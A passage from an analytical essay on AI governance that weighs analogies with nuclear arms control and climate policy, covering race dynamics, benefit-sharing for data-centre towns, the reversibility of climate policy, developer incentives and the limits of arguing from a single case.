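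Nuclear weapons are a better guide to this rivalry than climate change. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear weapons. One of them argues that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible once each superpower could destroy the other. If AI followed this pattern, the United States and China would be more likely to agree when neither was far ahead. But in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, the race is most dangerous when competition is close. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of China's.

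The nuclear comparison also fails in other ways. Governments controlled the bomb from the start, while private companies lead in AI. Inspectors can detect uranium by its radiation, but chips don't give off any. Anyone can copy a model's weights once they are public. Hiroshima also left no doubt about what the bomb could do.

### Lessons from climate policy

Resources draws four lessons from energy and climate policy. The essay calls AI "climate change on steroids" because its dangers are also global and perhaps irreversible, but could arrive much sooner. It also advises developers to consult the towns that host data centres and make sure they benefit. Governments, it says, should put part of AI's profits into permanent public funds and plan early for job losses.

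Most of this advice concerns who gains and loses from AI, which could decide whether a common rule is politically possible. Towns that depend on coal tend to defend it, but data centres have far fewer local supporters. Resources cites a report that opposition has halted or delayed roughly $156 billion of investment in them. If developers take the essay's advice and share the proceeds, they may win the kind of loyalty coal companies have.

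Second Thoughts takes a more hopeful view of the climate record, as a slow success. In the 1970s solar panels cost about 400 times as much as they did when the essay appeared, and few people could imagine a carmaker giving up petrol engines. Patient work by scientists, companies and campaigners changed that. The essay therefore advises people worried about AI to build organisations and political relationships now, so that they are ready when technical solutions appear.

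Some of the success has since been reversed. The essay's examples include the large US climate law of 2022 and General Motors' plan to stop making petrol cars, but Congress has since phased out the wind and solar tax credits, and General Motors has written off much of its spending on electric vehicles. *Is Climate Change Ungovernable?* argues that climate policy is always reversible and that further reversals are likely. Solar panels remain cheap, though. Slow success is worthwhile when damage builds up gradually, because every tonne of emissions avoided helps. Second Thoughts concedes that partial success would be worth nothing against the most extreme AI risks.

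### Whether the comparison assumes its conclusion

A sceptic can object that comparing AI with climate change assumes the danger it is supposed to demonstrate. Calling AI "climate change on steroids", for example, makes a disputed risk sound as well established as a measured one. Climate change also isn't good evidence about extinction. *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* describes a study, vetted by 19 experts, that put the chance of climate change killing everyone very near zero.

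The comparison between climate and AI concerns incentives, which people can judge before they know the size of the danger from AI. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster costing the world $100 trillion. For the world, the precaution is worth buying if the initial chance of disaster is above 0.02%. But a developer whose owners would bear a thousandth of the loss would gain from buying it only if that chance were above 20%. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 10% can therefore agree that the developer has too little reason to act.

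Someone who puts the danger at 0.001% would still be right to reject the precaution, whatever the facts about incentives. The climate comparison is a good argument against relying on companies to restrain themselves, but the case for an expensive rule also needs evidence about AI itself. Outside testing and incident reports are easier to justify because they cost less and help show how large the danger is.

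### How much one case can show

Climate change refutes the claim that competition always prevents shared, long-term harms, because a universal claim fails if there is even one counterexample. This is true however little climate change resembles AI. Predicting that competition will fail to prevent such harms from AI is harder, because that prediction depends on how similar the two cases are.

Suppose someone considers two views equally likely, an optimistic one in which competition prevents such harms 90% of the time and a pessimistic one in which it prevents them 30% of the time. Failure is seven times as likely on the pessimistic view, so the climate record should lower the optimistic view's probability from 50% to 12.5%. If there is only an even chance that AI resembles climate change in the ways that matter, the optimistic view's probability for AI should fall only to about 31%, which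 leaves the question unsettled.

Even that may be too large a shift. People tend to compare AI with climate change because climate policy has gone badly, and few people write essays about harms that companies prevented. We also can't rerun history to see what would have happened under different rules, a problem Hatz also finds in the nuclear comparisons.

Hatz argues that a comparison can still be useful where it breaks down, because it shows which policies won't transfer. Carbon trading is an example. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) proposes permits for AI, noting that emissions covered by the European Union's scheme have fallen by about 47%. Trading suits CO2 because a tonne does the same damage whoever emits it. But one training run can be far more dangerous than another of the same size, and the company willing to pay most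 for a permit might be planning the riskier one.
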